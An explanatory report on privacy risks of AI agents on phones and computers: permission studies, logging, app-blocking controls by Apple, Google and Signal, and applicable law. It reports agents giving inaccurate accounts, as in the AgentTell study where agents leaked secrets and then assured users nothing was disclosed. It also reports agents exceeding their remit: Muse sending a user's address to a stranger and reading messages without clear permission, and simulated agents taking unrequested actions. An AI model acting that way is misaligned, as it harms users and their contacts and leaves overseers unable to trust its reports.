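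An approval rate of 93% suggests that people get used to saying yes, which makes it easier to miss the occasional request they should refuse. The rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most requests from a useful agent should be reasonable.

The same survey suggests that users may overlook the risks of read-only access. 98% of respondents were more comfortable granting it, and 77% took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This makes sense for a coding agent, because reading a file can't break it, but a phone agent that only reads can still send a person's private messages to the operator. 59% of respondents would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. However, an assistant like Muse is much less useful without email access, which coding agents can usually do without.

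People also tend to accept that an agent needs the data it requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 205 US adults based on imagined scenarios. Participants chose the data an assistant would need for a task and then decided whether to share what it requested. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't require.

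Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognized that it wasn't. The researchers didn't randomly assign these beliefs, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the participants or the data. It still suggests that a prompt should explain why the agent is requesting data, and that a wrong explanation could do real harm. The participants were sharing invented data, but the researchers had also asked about their privacy concerns beforehand and warned them that the assistant might request too much, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

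Reviewing an agent's finished work has similar limits. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), an earlier study of message-writing agents, gave 300 people a scenario with invented personal data, such as replying to their mother's question about work. Participants wrote their own message and then compared it with an agent's draft. The researchers had deliberately picked drafts that disclosed sensitive details and didn't mention privacy until the comparison was over.

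Nearly half the participants preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. The harmful disclosure rate was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's draft had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had also sent the agent's. Many participants explained their choice by the draft's tone or wording. The results show that people can read a disclosure on the screen and approve it because the message sounds good. The study doesn't measure how often agents leak information, since every agent draft in it did.

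### "Always allow" and repeated requests

Many prompts include an option, such as "Always Allow," that lets users avoid future prompts. In a study of 16 people who use AI agents, 13 reported choosing "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026).

Users can correctly infer from the phrase that permission will last, but not what the agent might do with it in future situations. Matt Robb learned this when a permission he had given Muse for Facebook Marketplace let the agent send his address to a stranger.

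People are selective about choosing "always share". In the scenarios tested by Wu and colleagues, participants chose it for 34% of decisions on average and chose "never share" for 11%. The "always share" rate was 56% in entertainment and 22% in finance. A weakness of "always share" is that a person has to judge a whole category from one example. Someone who agrees to share every calendar entry might regret it when a therapy session appears there a month later.

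The available choices can also favor consent. Wu and colleagues modeled their four options on the permissions for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build for particular purposes. OpenAI offered an "always allow" option there but no "never share" option, so a person who didn't want to share something had to refuse every time.

Suppose Priya has a 10% chance of giving in each time an agent requests access to her photos. If each decision is independent, she has about a 65% chance of agreeing at least once in ten requests (1 − 0.9¹⁰). People who feel strongly will keep refusing, so the real figure would vary widely. A lasting "no" would let Priya decide once. Participants used "never share" more often after seeing the assistant request data it didn't need.

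### Frequent prompts or standing consent

People who tire of prompts could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

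The first group approved or refused every action. For the second, an AI model allowed some actions without asking and sent the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including access to private information. The message-reading figures in the table include both actions people approved and actions their rules allowed automatically.

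| | Approve every action | Model screens actions first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Participants whose agent read private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment for differences between actions, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The difference between the group with rules and the group with the screening model was less certain.

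Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules only postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that the agent was already under control, though Yan didn't test that explanation. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is poor evidence of protection.

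The firm rules did work. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, and the agent read none of their messages. The result is therefore a stronger argument against vague standing rules than against deciding in advance.

Yan's experiment is a limited guide to phone agents. Participants knew the data wasn't theirs, and some joined the group with rules after random assignment had ended. Sessions also lasted only about 11 minutes, too short to produce the fatigue that comes after months of prompts. With that fatigue, the group that saw every action might do worse.

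Offering better choices within each prompt may help more than changing the number of prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a system that offers permissions with a limited scope and reuses a decision only within that scope. Sixteen participants tried it on nine tasks involving files, a command line and messages. They chose a limited permission in 46% of decisions, compared with 13% under an ordinary prompt, and the system handled 42% of the agent's actions without asking again. The study was small, and its participants already used agents and were recruited partly through university mailing lists.

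For Priya's dinner, such a prompt might offer a choice between "messages with Sam, until the table is booked" and "all messages, always". She could approve the first option once, and the agent wouldn't have to stop and ask her at every search. For email, the operator's software would have to enforce that limit, since Gmail has no permission scope that narrow.

Another proposal is to have software predict what the user would choose. Wu and colleagues built a model that matched participants' decisions 85% of the time. A prediction could reasonably handle a music preference, but for a therapy appointment it would replace Priya's consent with a guess about what she would choose.

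The evidence favors asking users for permission less often but more precisely. An agent could request approval when it first wants a new kind of sensitive data or wants to send data to a new recipient, and offer to limit that approval's scope and duration. Routine steps within those limits wouldn't need another prompt. Companies should ask separately for permission to train on the data, because an agent doesn't need that permission to complete a task such as booking a restaurant table.

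### Why the agent's own account is unreliable

After the dinner, Priya could ask her agent what it read and whom it told, but browser agents often misreport whom they told. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on six models in 9,760 sessions with imitation websites. Each agent had instructions not to tell any website about the user's other accounts or personal details. In one task, the agent read a trade union's membership list and later registered the user for a community event. It could register the user through the union or without naming an organization.

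Agents that had learned the user was a union member chose the union's route in 90% of sessions, which revealed the membership to the event's website. Across all tasks, agents that knew a secret revealed it through such choices in 61% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it hadn't disclosed anything personal. Agents therefore leaked a secret and then gave a false assurance in about one in five sessions where they knew one.

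The agents weren't necessarily lying. Shahriar and colleagues concluded that they often failed to recognize that a choice could disclose something. The websites were built to offer a revealing option next to a neutral one, so leaks may be rarer on ordinary sites. The test also covered disclosures to websites, not to the operator. But an agent that doesn't notice a disclosure can't report it, and Muse's doubtful explanation to Jason Aten showed a similar weakness in a commercial product.

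The page where an assistant displays its memories can be incomplete too. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They posed as invented users with unusual personal details, held about 3,800 conversations, and then checked which details the assistants could recall. The visible memory contained, on average, about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had stored. After the researchers had deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the details, including health information. An incomplete list that looks complete can mislead users even if its designers didn't intend it to.

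As with a canary phrase, Priya can learn something from a specific, correct answer, but not much from a denial, because the agent may not have looked or may still mention the fact in another conversation.

### What a log outside the model adds

A log is more reliable if the software around the model writes it than if the model does. When the model requests a search of Priya's messages, that software has to run the search, so it can record the time, the account, the number of messages returned and where it sent them. The model can't omit the search from this log or describe it more favorably. The log can still be incomplete if its designers leave out some of the routes data can take, and Priya has to trust whoever runs the software.

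Android has the beginnings of such a record. The on-screen marker that stays visible while Gemini operates an app works well for someone holding the phone, but people who delegate a task usually want to do something else and may not see it. Google also plans to add a list to Android's Privacy Dashboard, a settings page that already shows which apps have used permissions such as the camera or location. The list would show which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used.

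Because Android, rather than the model, would produce this record, it could show that an assistant had opened the messaging app when nobody asked it to. But as Google describes it, the record wouldn't show what the assistant read there or whether the text left the phone. Priya would see that Gemini had used her calendar, but not that it had read the entry for her therapy session. If she became suspicious on Friday about something that happened on Monday, Android's record of it would be gone.

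Google hasn't made clear whether the list will include an assistant that reads notifications without opening the app they came from, which is how Muse got the Signal message on Android. Android also can't detect a connector moving mail from Google's servers to Meta's, so only the operator or the mail service could log that transfer.

A useful log entry for the dinner might read "100 messages with Sam, sent to the operator's model, deleted after the task". The phone could confirm the 100 messages with Sam if they came from the phone, but Priya would have to rely on the operator to confirm the deletion. The log should leave out the text of the messages, because a complete copy would create another store of private data that a thief or a suspicious partner could find.

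## What can users, their contacts and app makers block?

A complete log of the agent's work on the dinner would show Priya that it had read 100 of her messages with Sam, but Sam would never see the log. Sam wrote many of those messages, including the ones about the divorce, and nobody asked Sam's permission before the agent read them.

Priya can limit what an agent reads on her devices. The maker of a messaging app can limit what agents read in that app on every phone that runs it. Sam can't change anything on Priya's phone, so Sam depends on her choices and the app maker's.

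### Consent from one side of a conversation

EFF treats letting an agent send messages and letting it read replies as different privacy concerns in a guide to using Siri and Gemini with messaging apps. Priya can agree to share a message she wrote, but if the agent reads Sam's reply, it is less clear that she can agree on Sam's behalf.

Sam arguably gave up control by sending the message. Priya could always forward it or read it aloud to her sister, and few people think she needs Sam's permission to back up her phone. Asking every contact for permission would also be impractical. If Priya had 300 contacts, her agent would have to write to all of them before its first search, and each request would reveal that she uses an agent.

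But Sam sent those messages trusting Priya to decide what to pass on and to remember that a divorce is private. An agent looking for Sam's diet sends the surrounding messages to its operator without making that judgment. Sam may also have written some of them years before phone agents existed, and so couldn't have considered the risk.

Priya's consent is therefore a better justification for choosing a restaurant than for training a model on Sam's account of the divorce. She only left a default setting unchanged, which is a poor substitute for Sam's agreement.

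Group chats make the problem worse, because one member's agent can read everyone's messages. Suppose someone in a 15-person family group has blocked every agent on their own phone, and each of the other 14 members has an independent 10% chance of using an agent that reads the chat. The chance that at least one agent reads that person's messages is about 77% (1 − 0.9¹⁴).

Sam can save sensitive news for a phone call or ask Priya to keep agents out of their chat, but can't check whether she has done so. According to Signal's help page *Screen Security*, the setting of that name blocks screenshots only on the user's own device and doesn't stop someone else from taking one on theirs.

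### Excluding apps from Siri AI

Since iOS 27.2, released in October 2026, iPhone users can keep Siri AI out of particular apps. They open Siri in the phone's settings, tap Excluded Apps and add the apps. On December 1, Evans (2026) recommended the setting in *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri* for people who want to protect sensitive work emails or plans for a surprise party.

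A settings page called App Access brought together controls that had been hard to find. In mid-October, Adorno (2026), in *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever*, told readers to open it, choose an app and turn off "Learn from this App." Another switch kept an app's content out of search. Neither users nor developers could stop onscreen awareness from reading a particular app, so preventing that meant turning off Siri AI altogether.

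EFF had campaigned for a simple way to keep the system's AI out of an app, even if that meant losing some features. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the new option because many AI features need cloud processing, which can send the contents of a secure messaging app off the phone without the user's knowledge.

Excluding an app from Siri AI disables some features. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), an anoni.net community article, summarizes EFF's findings. If Priya excludes Messages, Siri AI can no longer read her texts aloud or reply to them, which she might miss while driving. If she excludes Signal, she can't ask Siri about anything on its screen, such as an address in an open chat. EFF took these losses as a sign that the setting works. Because the setting also controls search and suggestions, an excluded app's content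 may disappear from ordinary searches of the phone.

Siri AI can read an app until the user excludes it, so the setting helps only people who know about it. The same update, iOS 27.2, also let Siri AI draw on more data, including photos attached in Messages, voicemails, calendar guest lists and Safari browsing history. Someone who installed it and changed nothing gave Siri AI more access than before.

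Priya also has to exclude a whole app, even if she only wants to protect her messages with Sam. EFF has asked Apple for an option to use only AI features that run on the device, like one Samsung has offered. With that option, Siri AI could still search her messages for Sam's diet without sending them to a server.

### Gemini's separate controls

Google uses several settings where Apple now uses one list. On Google's Connected Apps page, users must connect an app before Gemini can access it directly. EFF preferred this opt-in approach but found the menus less intuitive than Apple's. Signal doesn't support the feature, so it isn't on the page and Gemini can't open its messages that way.

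But Gemini may still read Signal messages through notifications or the screen. It can read notifications when the Device Assistance setting is on. EFF expects that most people already have it on, because basic functions such as timers also need it.

The setting for automatic screen reading, called screen context, has changed since EFF reviewed it in October. By November 29, Google had split it into one option for screen text and another for screenshots, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). Users can turn off either one, but only for all apps at once. The manual "Ask about…" command still works when both are off.

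| Control | What it limits | Can users set it for each app? | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded Apps, for Siri AI | Access to an app's content, including questions about its screen | Yes; apps are included until excluded | Siri's help with that app |
| Connected Apps, for Gemini | Direct access to an app | Yes; apps are off until connected | Gemini's ability to use the app directly |
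| Device Assistance, for Gemini | Reading notifications | No | Timers and other basic functions |
| Screen context, for Gemini | Automatic reading of the screen | No | Automatic help with what is on display |

EFF wants Google to let people block notification reading and screen context app by app. For now, someone who wants to keep using Gemini's timers but protect Signal notifications can set Signal to hide the sender's name and the message in them. This works against any agent that reads notifications, including Muse, but the user then has to open Signal to see who wrote.

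### What Signal blocks

Signal runs on both the sender's and the recipient's phones, so its default settings can protect Ana's messages on Ben's phone even if Ben does nothing. On November 20, 2026, Signal announced that it would restrict how the assistants built into iOS and Android capture the app's screen.

On iOS 27, Signal now blocks all screenshots of its chats, including the small previews that appear when a user switches between apps. The setting, Block Siri AI, is on by default. On Android, when Signal detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen, it turns on an older setting, Screen security, which also blocks all screenshots. Ben can turn Screen security off from a prompt. According to Signal's published code, that prompt then won't reappear for 90 days.

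Signal chose the narrower approach on Android because, on many phones other than Google's Pixel, it can't reliably tell when it has blocked a user's screenshot. The screenshot would fail without explanation, and users might think the app was broken. Ben can avoid relying on detection by turning on Screen security himself.

The main drawback is that people can't take screenshots of their own chats, which they may want to do to save travel directions or keep a record of threats. Signal can't block an assistant's screenshots without also blocking the user's, and Whittaker complained that system makers give developers no easy way to restrict AI access without "drastic compromises to the core user experience". Users can turn the protection off, but doing so may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

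Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, called Signal's change "a useful new barrier", but Whittaker acknowledged that agents might still get messages from files stored on the device. On Android, blocking screenshots also doesn't hide text from an accessibility service or remove it from notifications.

Signal's new measures would not have stopped Muse in the Reuters tests, because Muse read notifications on the Android phone and Signal's Mac app has no such block.

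Signal left out the Mac because it found no reliable way for a Mac app to prevent screenshots. macOS lets an app protect itself against continuous screen recording, but most agents take individual screenshots. Signal advises Mac users to add Signal to Excluded Apps, which macOS 27 also has. That keeps Siri AI from reading their messages but doesn't restrict Muse.

### Signal's two requests

Whittaker asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to opt their apps out of AI access. The opt-out would cover the screen, files, notifications and other system features, and the app would have to remain fully usable. Whittaker also asked for better technical documentation of what the agents read and how they process it.

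The existing settings don't meet the first request. Excluded Apps leaves the decision to each user, so Ana is protected only if Ben finds the setting and uses it. Google lets developers opt out of Connected Apps, but not out of notification reading or screen context. An opt-out built into the operating system could also distinguish an assistant's screenshots from the user's. Signal could then protect Ana from the assistant's screenshots and still let Ben take a screenshot to save directions.

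Better documentation would help even if system makers refused to provide the opt-out. Signal could warn people about routes it otherwise wouldn't know about, and outside researchers would know which traffic to look for in a test.

Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, reported that Apple, Google and Microsoft didn't immediately respond. Three days later, Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, reported that Google and Microsoft had declined to comment and that Apple still hadn't replied. Whittaker wrote that Signal was "cautiously optimistic" about private discussions because companies such as Google and Apple were engaging with it. Neither company appears to have publicly accepted either request by early December.

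### Apple's new controls on the Mac

Apple has been more willing to restrict other companies' agents. In an October 2 announcement quoted by Gruber, it accused some developers of using Full Disk Access to expose people's data "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple named no developer, but Heer thought it was clearly responding to Jason Aten's report about Muse.

The announcement promised stricter controls without describing them. Apple introduced them on November 16 in a test version of macOS 27.3, which *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) examined. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to what the user selects. To grant full access, the user has to click "Bypass System Protections", press a red button for each kind of data, turn on access and enter a password. A warning symbol then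 stays beside the app in the settings.

This partly addresses Tsai's earlier complaint that users could share only everything or nothing. Priya should now be able to let a Mac agent read her documents without giving it access to her messages. Apple also added narrower choices to a separate permission that lets an app control the Mac. Excluding Signal from the apps an agent may control could block part of the method the Reuters testers used, but it's less clear whether that would stop the agent from capturing the whole screen.

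Apple's changes apply only to new requests, so someone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September won't be prompted to reconsider. Existing Muse users are the most likely to have granted it before the risks were widely reported. A single prompt to confirm the permission would therefore help them more than extra warnings for new users.

Apps also still can't specify to macOS which folders they need or check which ones the user has shared, so developers have to explain the choices to users. Apple advises users to contact the developer if they aren't sure what to choose. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubted that users would understand the consequences of the different combinations.

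Tsai also wanted a read-only option. Read-only access would keep an app from damaging files, but it would do little for privacy, because a cloud agent that can read a file can still upload it.

Gruber worried in October that Apple would make the permission too hard for experts to use. After seeing the test version, he thought the changes gave users more control. Viticci (2026) was similarly relieved in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*.

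### Lost features and overridden choices

Blocking an agent can also block software that people depend on. When Signal first prevented screenshots on Windows in 2025, to keep its chats out of Microsoft's Recall feature, it used technology normally meant to stop people from copying films. Signal warned that some screen readers and magnifiers might not work properly. Apple is trying to avoid this problem in its Mac changes by letting makers of assistive technology apply for an exemption from the new steps.

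An exemption for screen readers wouldn't help everyone, though. A blind person might want Siri AI to describe a photo that a friend sent on Signal, but Signal blocks that kind of access. This is a good reason to let users turn the protection off, as Signal does.

Signal's default can also seem paternalistic. Ben owns his phone, but Signal stops him from taking screenshots or showing a chat to an assistant until he changes a setting. Signal relies on users not changing the default to keep its protection turned on, as Meta does to keep AI training turned on.

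But the two defaults have different consequences. Ben can turn off Signal's default with little inconvenience if he dislikes it, but if an agent uploads Ana's message because he never changed a setting, neither of them can reliably undo the upload. Ben's choice also affects Ana, so his wishes aren't the only consideration.

The case for overriding the user is weaker when an app contains only the user's own information. A bank might want to keep an agent from reading Priya's balance, but it's her information, and she may have a good reason to share it with budgeting software. The bank can reasonably insist on secure access and fraud protection, but unlike Signal, it can't claim to be protecting someone else's privacy.

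### When blocking shuts out competitors

An opt-out designed for Signal could also help dominant companies keep out agents that threaten their business. SC Media's *Signal blocks AI agents from accessing private messages* (2026) describes Signal's move as part of a wider trend, with Amazon, Walmart and several financial institutions putting up barriers against unauthorized AI bots. Shops legitimately worry about fraud and overloaded servers, but they may also prefer customers who browse their recommendations to agents that look for the lowest price elsewhere.

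A shop's prices contain no one's personal information, so privacy is a poor reason to hide them from an agent. A system maker could therefore limit a privacy opt-out to content such as private messages and health records. Alternatively, it could let users override any app's opt-out. That would stop a shop from imposing a ban on Priya, but it would also let Ben expose Ana's messages.

Signal could reduce that risk by telling the other people in a chat when someone turns off its protection, as it already does when someone changes the timer for disappearing messages. Ana would then know that Ben's protection was off before she mentioned her biopsy. But the notice would also reveal something about Ben's settings, and it wouldn't appear if an agent read the chat another way.

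Operating system owners have an even stronger position than the shops, because they make the rules and also run agents that compete under them. Heer had feared the kind of imbalance seen on the Mac, where a user must click through a series of warnings to give Muse full access, while Siri AI can read apps unless the user excludes them.

A difference in risk could justify different treatment. Apple has designed its servers to keep itself from reading requests, and Meta's standard Muse machine has no such barrier. But if that is the reason, Apple could give lighter warnings to any agent whose operator can prove that it can't read the data. A rule based on which company made the agent would favor Siri AI even over a rival with equally strong protections.

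The same conflict has kept Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Apple (2026) blamed regulators, saying they refused to engage on solutions that would preserve privacy and security. The dispute is over the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open some of their features to competitors. Apple says regulators interpret the law as requiring nearly unlimited device access for any AI system, including the ability to act without the user's continuing control. This is Apple's account of the regulators' position, and Apple benefits if equal access for rivals sounds reckless.

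Apple could give other agents the same access as Siri AI and still let users limit it, by making Excluded Apps apply to every agent. If Priya excluded Messages, neither Siri AI nor a competitor could read it on that device. Google could do the same on Android with a single list covering the screen, notifications and direct connections for every agent, including Gemini. Such a list wouldn't cover mail that an operator collects directly from another company's servers. To stop that, Priya would have to disconnect the account.

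## Which laws apply, and what are regulators doing?

Most of the laws that apply to phone agents predate them, so regulators and courts have to assess agents using familiar questions: whether a company misled people, whether their consent was valid, whether a task needed the data, and who has to agree before someone else can listen to a conversation.

### Was the disclosure deceptive?

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its main substitute is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar consumer protection laws. Under the Commission's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to that person's choices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

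Phia would be a fairly easy deception case, because its privacy policy contradicted what its extension did. Muse's list of connectors would be harder, because a regulator would have to argue that the list falsely implied Muse couldn't read an app the user hadn't connected. A survey could help show that ordinary users read the list that way. It would be harder still to call the training defaults at Meta and OpenAI deceptive, since both companies disclose them.

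Deception law also makes voluntary promises enforceable. Meta didn't have to promise to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems, but now that it has, breaking the promise could expose it to a lawsuit. But a company can reduce its risk by promising less. For example, Meta's policy on how long it keeps Meta AI data is so vague that almost nothing Meta did would break it.

### Montana's investigation of Muse

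On November 23, 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation of Meta over its AI agent, Muse. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), the investigation will examine whether Meta broke Montana's consumer protection laws by failing to keep the product safe and secure. Knudsen didn't name the other states in the announcement.

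Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, which lets an attorney general collect a company's records before filing a lawsuit. Meta must hand over all its documents on what it does with Muse users' data and on any profiles of the people in those users' lives. The demand also covers minors' use of Muse and how well Meta's age checks work. Meta has 30 days to respond, or until about December 23 if the period began with the announcement.

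The investigation follows reports that Muse read emails and texts without permission, built profiles of users' friends and family, and exposed details such as bank balances across accounts, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. The evidence for these allegations is uneven. Muse could read messages through permissions that people had forgotten or misunderstood, but it may have invented the bank balances. KISS FM attributed the exposure to shared chat links, but the employee in Paul's report found the balances in a message about weather and tides.

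The facts behind the allegation about profiles are less disputed, because Meta has said that Muse learns about the people its users interact with. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed the agent's memory of their friends, family and contacts. But someone who has never used Muse may not have seen Meta's statements about it, so arguing that Meta deceived them would be awkward. The states might do better to argue that the practice is unfair.

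Before the investigation, Meta called the reported problems isolated and said Muse reaches other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant. That is a good defense against a claim that Muse bypassed a phone's protections, but a weaker one against a claim that Meta misled people about what those permissions covered.

The demand could give the states records that reporters don't have, such as ones showing whether the bank balances belonged to any Muse user. It is not a finding that Meta broke the law.

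Montana sued Meta under the same consumer law in 2023, accusing the company of misrepresenting how much sexual and drug-related content Instagram users could see. The state sought an injunction and up to $10,000 for each violation, StateScoop reported. KISS FM reported that Knudsen had secured a settlement over addictive design at Facebook and Instagram three months before the Muse investigation.

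Moon (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*, that a coalition of state attorneys general had also requested documents from OpenAI. OpenAI launched dots more than three months later, so dots can't have prompted the request.

### Was the consent valid?

Even an accurate privacy policy doesn't inform users who never read it, yet US courts often enforce terms that a user accepted with a click. The legal scholars Robin Bradley Kar and Xiaowei Yu have challenged this. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, a response to them in *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, summarizes their view that some supposed privacy contracts are little more than "pseudo-contract", which courts shouldn't recognize as binding. If courts agreed, Meta couldn't defend a surprising use of data just by pointing to a clause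 in its policy.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already sets a higher standard. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", and EPIC's *Data Minimization* notes that clicking "I accept" on a long, confusing policy doesn't qualify. Doing nothing doesn't qualify either, so an operator couldn't treat a switch Priya left on as her consent to training.

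This wouldn't necessarily make the default illegal in Europe, because consent is only one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data. An operator could rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the rights of the people concerned, and those people can object. That ground isn't enough for health information, which requires explicit consent or another specific exception. The operator of Ben's agent might have a lawful reason to read that Ana is free on Wednesday, but it would also need one of those exceptions to use the news of her biopsy.

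### Did the task need the data?

Two other GDPR principles apply even when someone has given valid consent. Purpose limitation means a company must collect data for a specified purpose and can't later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Data minimization means the company may process only the data necessary for that purpose.

Under these principles, Priya's agent could probably search Sam's messages for food preferences but shouldn't retrieve the titles of her appointments. Training a model on the results is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. An operator might try to avoid these limits by defining the purpose as "providing a personal assistant", which would make almost any data seem necessary. But a purpose that vague might not count as specified.

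Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide in February 2026 that applies these principles to agents. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, described it as the first guidance this elaborate from a European authority. The UK's regulator had published a shorter commentary the month before. The Spanish guide doesn't create new law, but it shows how the AEPD interprets the GDPR, which it enforces in Spain.

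AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) warns that uncontrolled access to mailboxes, notes and conversations could lead to massive processing that violates data minimization, including processing of data about people who merely appear in the files. The guide also says that an agent effectively sends information out whenever it calls an outside service, and that the user may not see this happen. Its suggested remedies include filtering what the agent receives, dividing its memory into compartments and setting strict retention periods.

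The AEPD compares an agent that arranges an employee's business trip with an office assistant or travel agency doing the same. It recommends starting with the same legal analysis for all three, then considering what the agent changes. This is a useful check on claims that agents are too new for existing rules. For example, an employer might let an assistant check a diary for travel dates, but probably wouldn't let them copy the whole diary.

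About 20 US states have general privacy laws, and most also limit data collection. They usually let a company collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company can loosen the limit by disclosing more purposes. Maryland's law is stricter because it ties collection to a product or service that the person has requested. Sam requested nothing, so the Maryland rule, read literally, might stop Priya's agent from handling Sam's data at all, though a court would probably look for a less drastic interpretation.

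### Who is responsible when the user gives the order?

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Phone agents complicate this division because the user chooses the task. The AEPD says an agent's behavior is influenced by its developers, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user, who sets its goals and chooses its tools.

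The answer is clearest when a business deploys an agent for its own work. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the business remains responsible if it determines the purposes and essential means of the data processing, even when the agent acts by itself. The company supplying the agent may then be a processor. Iglesias notes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that these roles need specific analysis when the agent is another company's service.

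For someone like Priya, the question is less settled. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which probably include arranging dinner with a friend, and the AEPD left domestic use out of its guide. But the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such activities, so an operator can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that Priya gave the order.

The operator also makes many of the important decisions, such as which model reads Sam's messages, how long to keep the screenshots and what the agent remembers. These decisions are a strong argument for treating the operator as a controller, perhaps jointly with others. The argument is stronger if the operator trains on the messages, because training serves its own purpose rather than Priya's. The AEPD counts shifting all responsibility to the user as one of the threats that agents pose.

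If the operator is a controller, Sam would have rights against it in Europe even without having used the agent. Sam could ask what data it holds and, in many cases, have the data deleted. But it would be hard for Sam to find out that the operator holds any. Controllers generally have to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. An operator whose agents read millions of address books would almost certainly claim that exception.

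European regulators may have to answer these questions about OpenAI's dots before Meta's Muse or Apple's Siri AI. OpenAI offers dots worldwide, while Meta launched Muse in the United States and Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU.

### Whose consent does a conversation need?

Wiretap laws come closest to protecting Sam in the United States, because they cover conversations rather than accounts. *Eavesdropping by Algorithm* traces them from California's Invasion of Privacy Act to the federal Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to email and other digital communications in 1986. Federal law generally allows interception if one participant consents, so Priya's permission would usually be enough. California requires everyone in the conversation to consent. Its law has become a central tool in privacy lawsuits over agentic AI, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part I*.

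Sam would still face two obstacles in a California court. One is timing. US communications law distinguishes between intercepting a message in transit and accessing one in storage, as the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, explains. A Signal message has already reached the phone when it appears in a notification, so Meta could argue that Muse didn't intercept anything. Sam could reply that an agent that copies each message within a second of its arrival is effectively listening in, but that argument wouldn't work for a search through last year's mail. The federal law on stored messages also lets the recipient authorize access.

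Sam would also have to show that the operator was an outsider to the conversation rather than a tool Priya was using, like a tape recorder. California courts disagree about how to decide this. In 2025, a federal judge let wiretap claims proceed in *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about Google's call-center software, because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its AI, whether or not it did so. Other judges have required evidence that the company used the data for itself.

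Live phone calls fit these laws better. When Meta tested a version of Muse's calling feature with human callers, the user received a transcript. If Muse produced one by recording a California receptionist who hadn't been told, the receptionist could have a stronger claim than Sam.

An agent may also need permission from the app or website. Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raises the question of who can authorize access when an agent acts for a user, according to Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied to Agentic AI*. One law used in such disputes is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to combat hacking. If a user's permission isn't enough under that law, app makers will be able to block agents with legal threats as well as technical barriers.

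Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law center, argues that the federal law on stored communications also requires police to get a warrant for a user's prompts and an AI model's responses. Police would have to justify their request to a judge, but this wouldn't reduce the amount of Sam's data stored on the server.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Two lawsuits over older voice assistants raised similar questions about consent. Users alleged that Siri and Google Assistant had recorded private conversations after mistaking ordinary speech for a command such as "Hey Siri". They also said the recordings had reached outsiders or influenced advertising. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, with up to $20 per device for people who filed claims. Google agreed to pay $68 million in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

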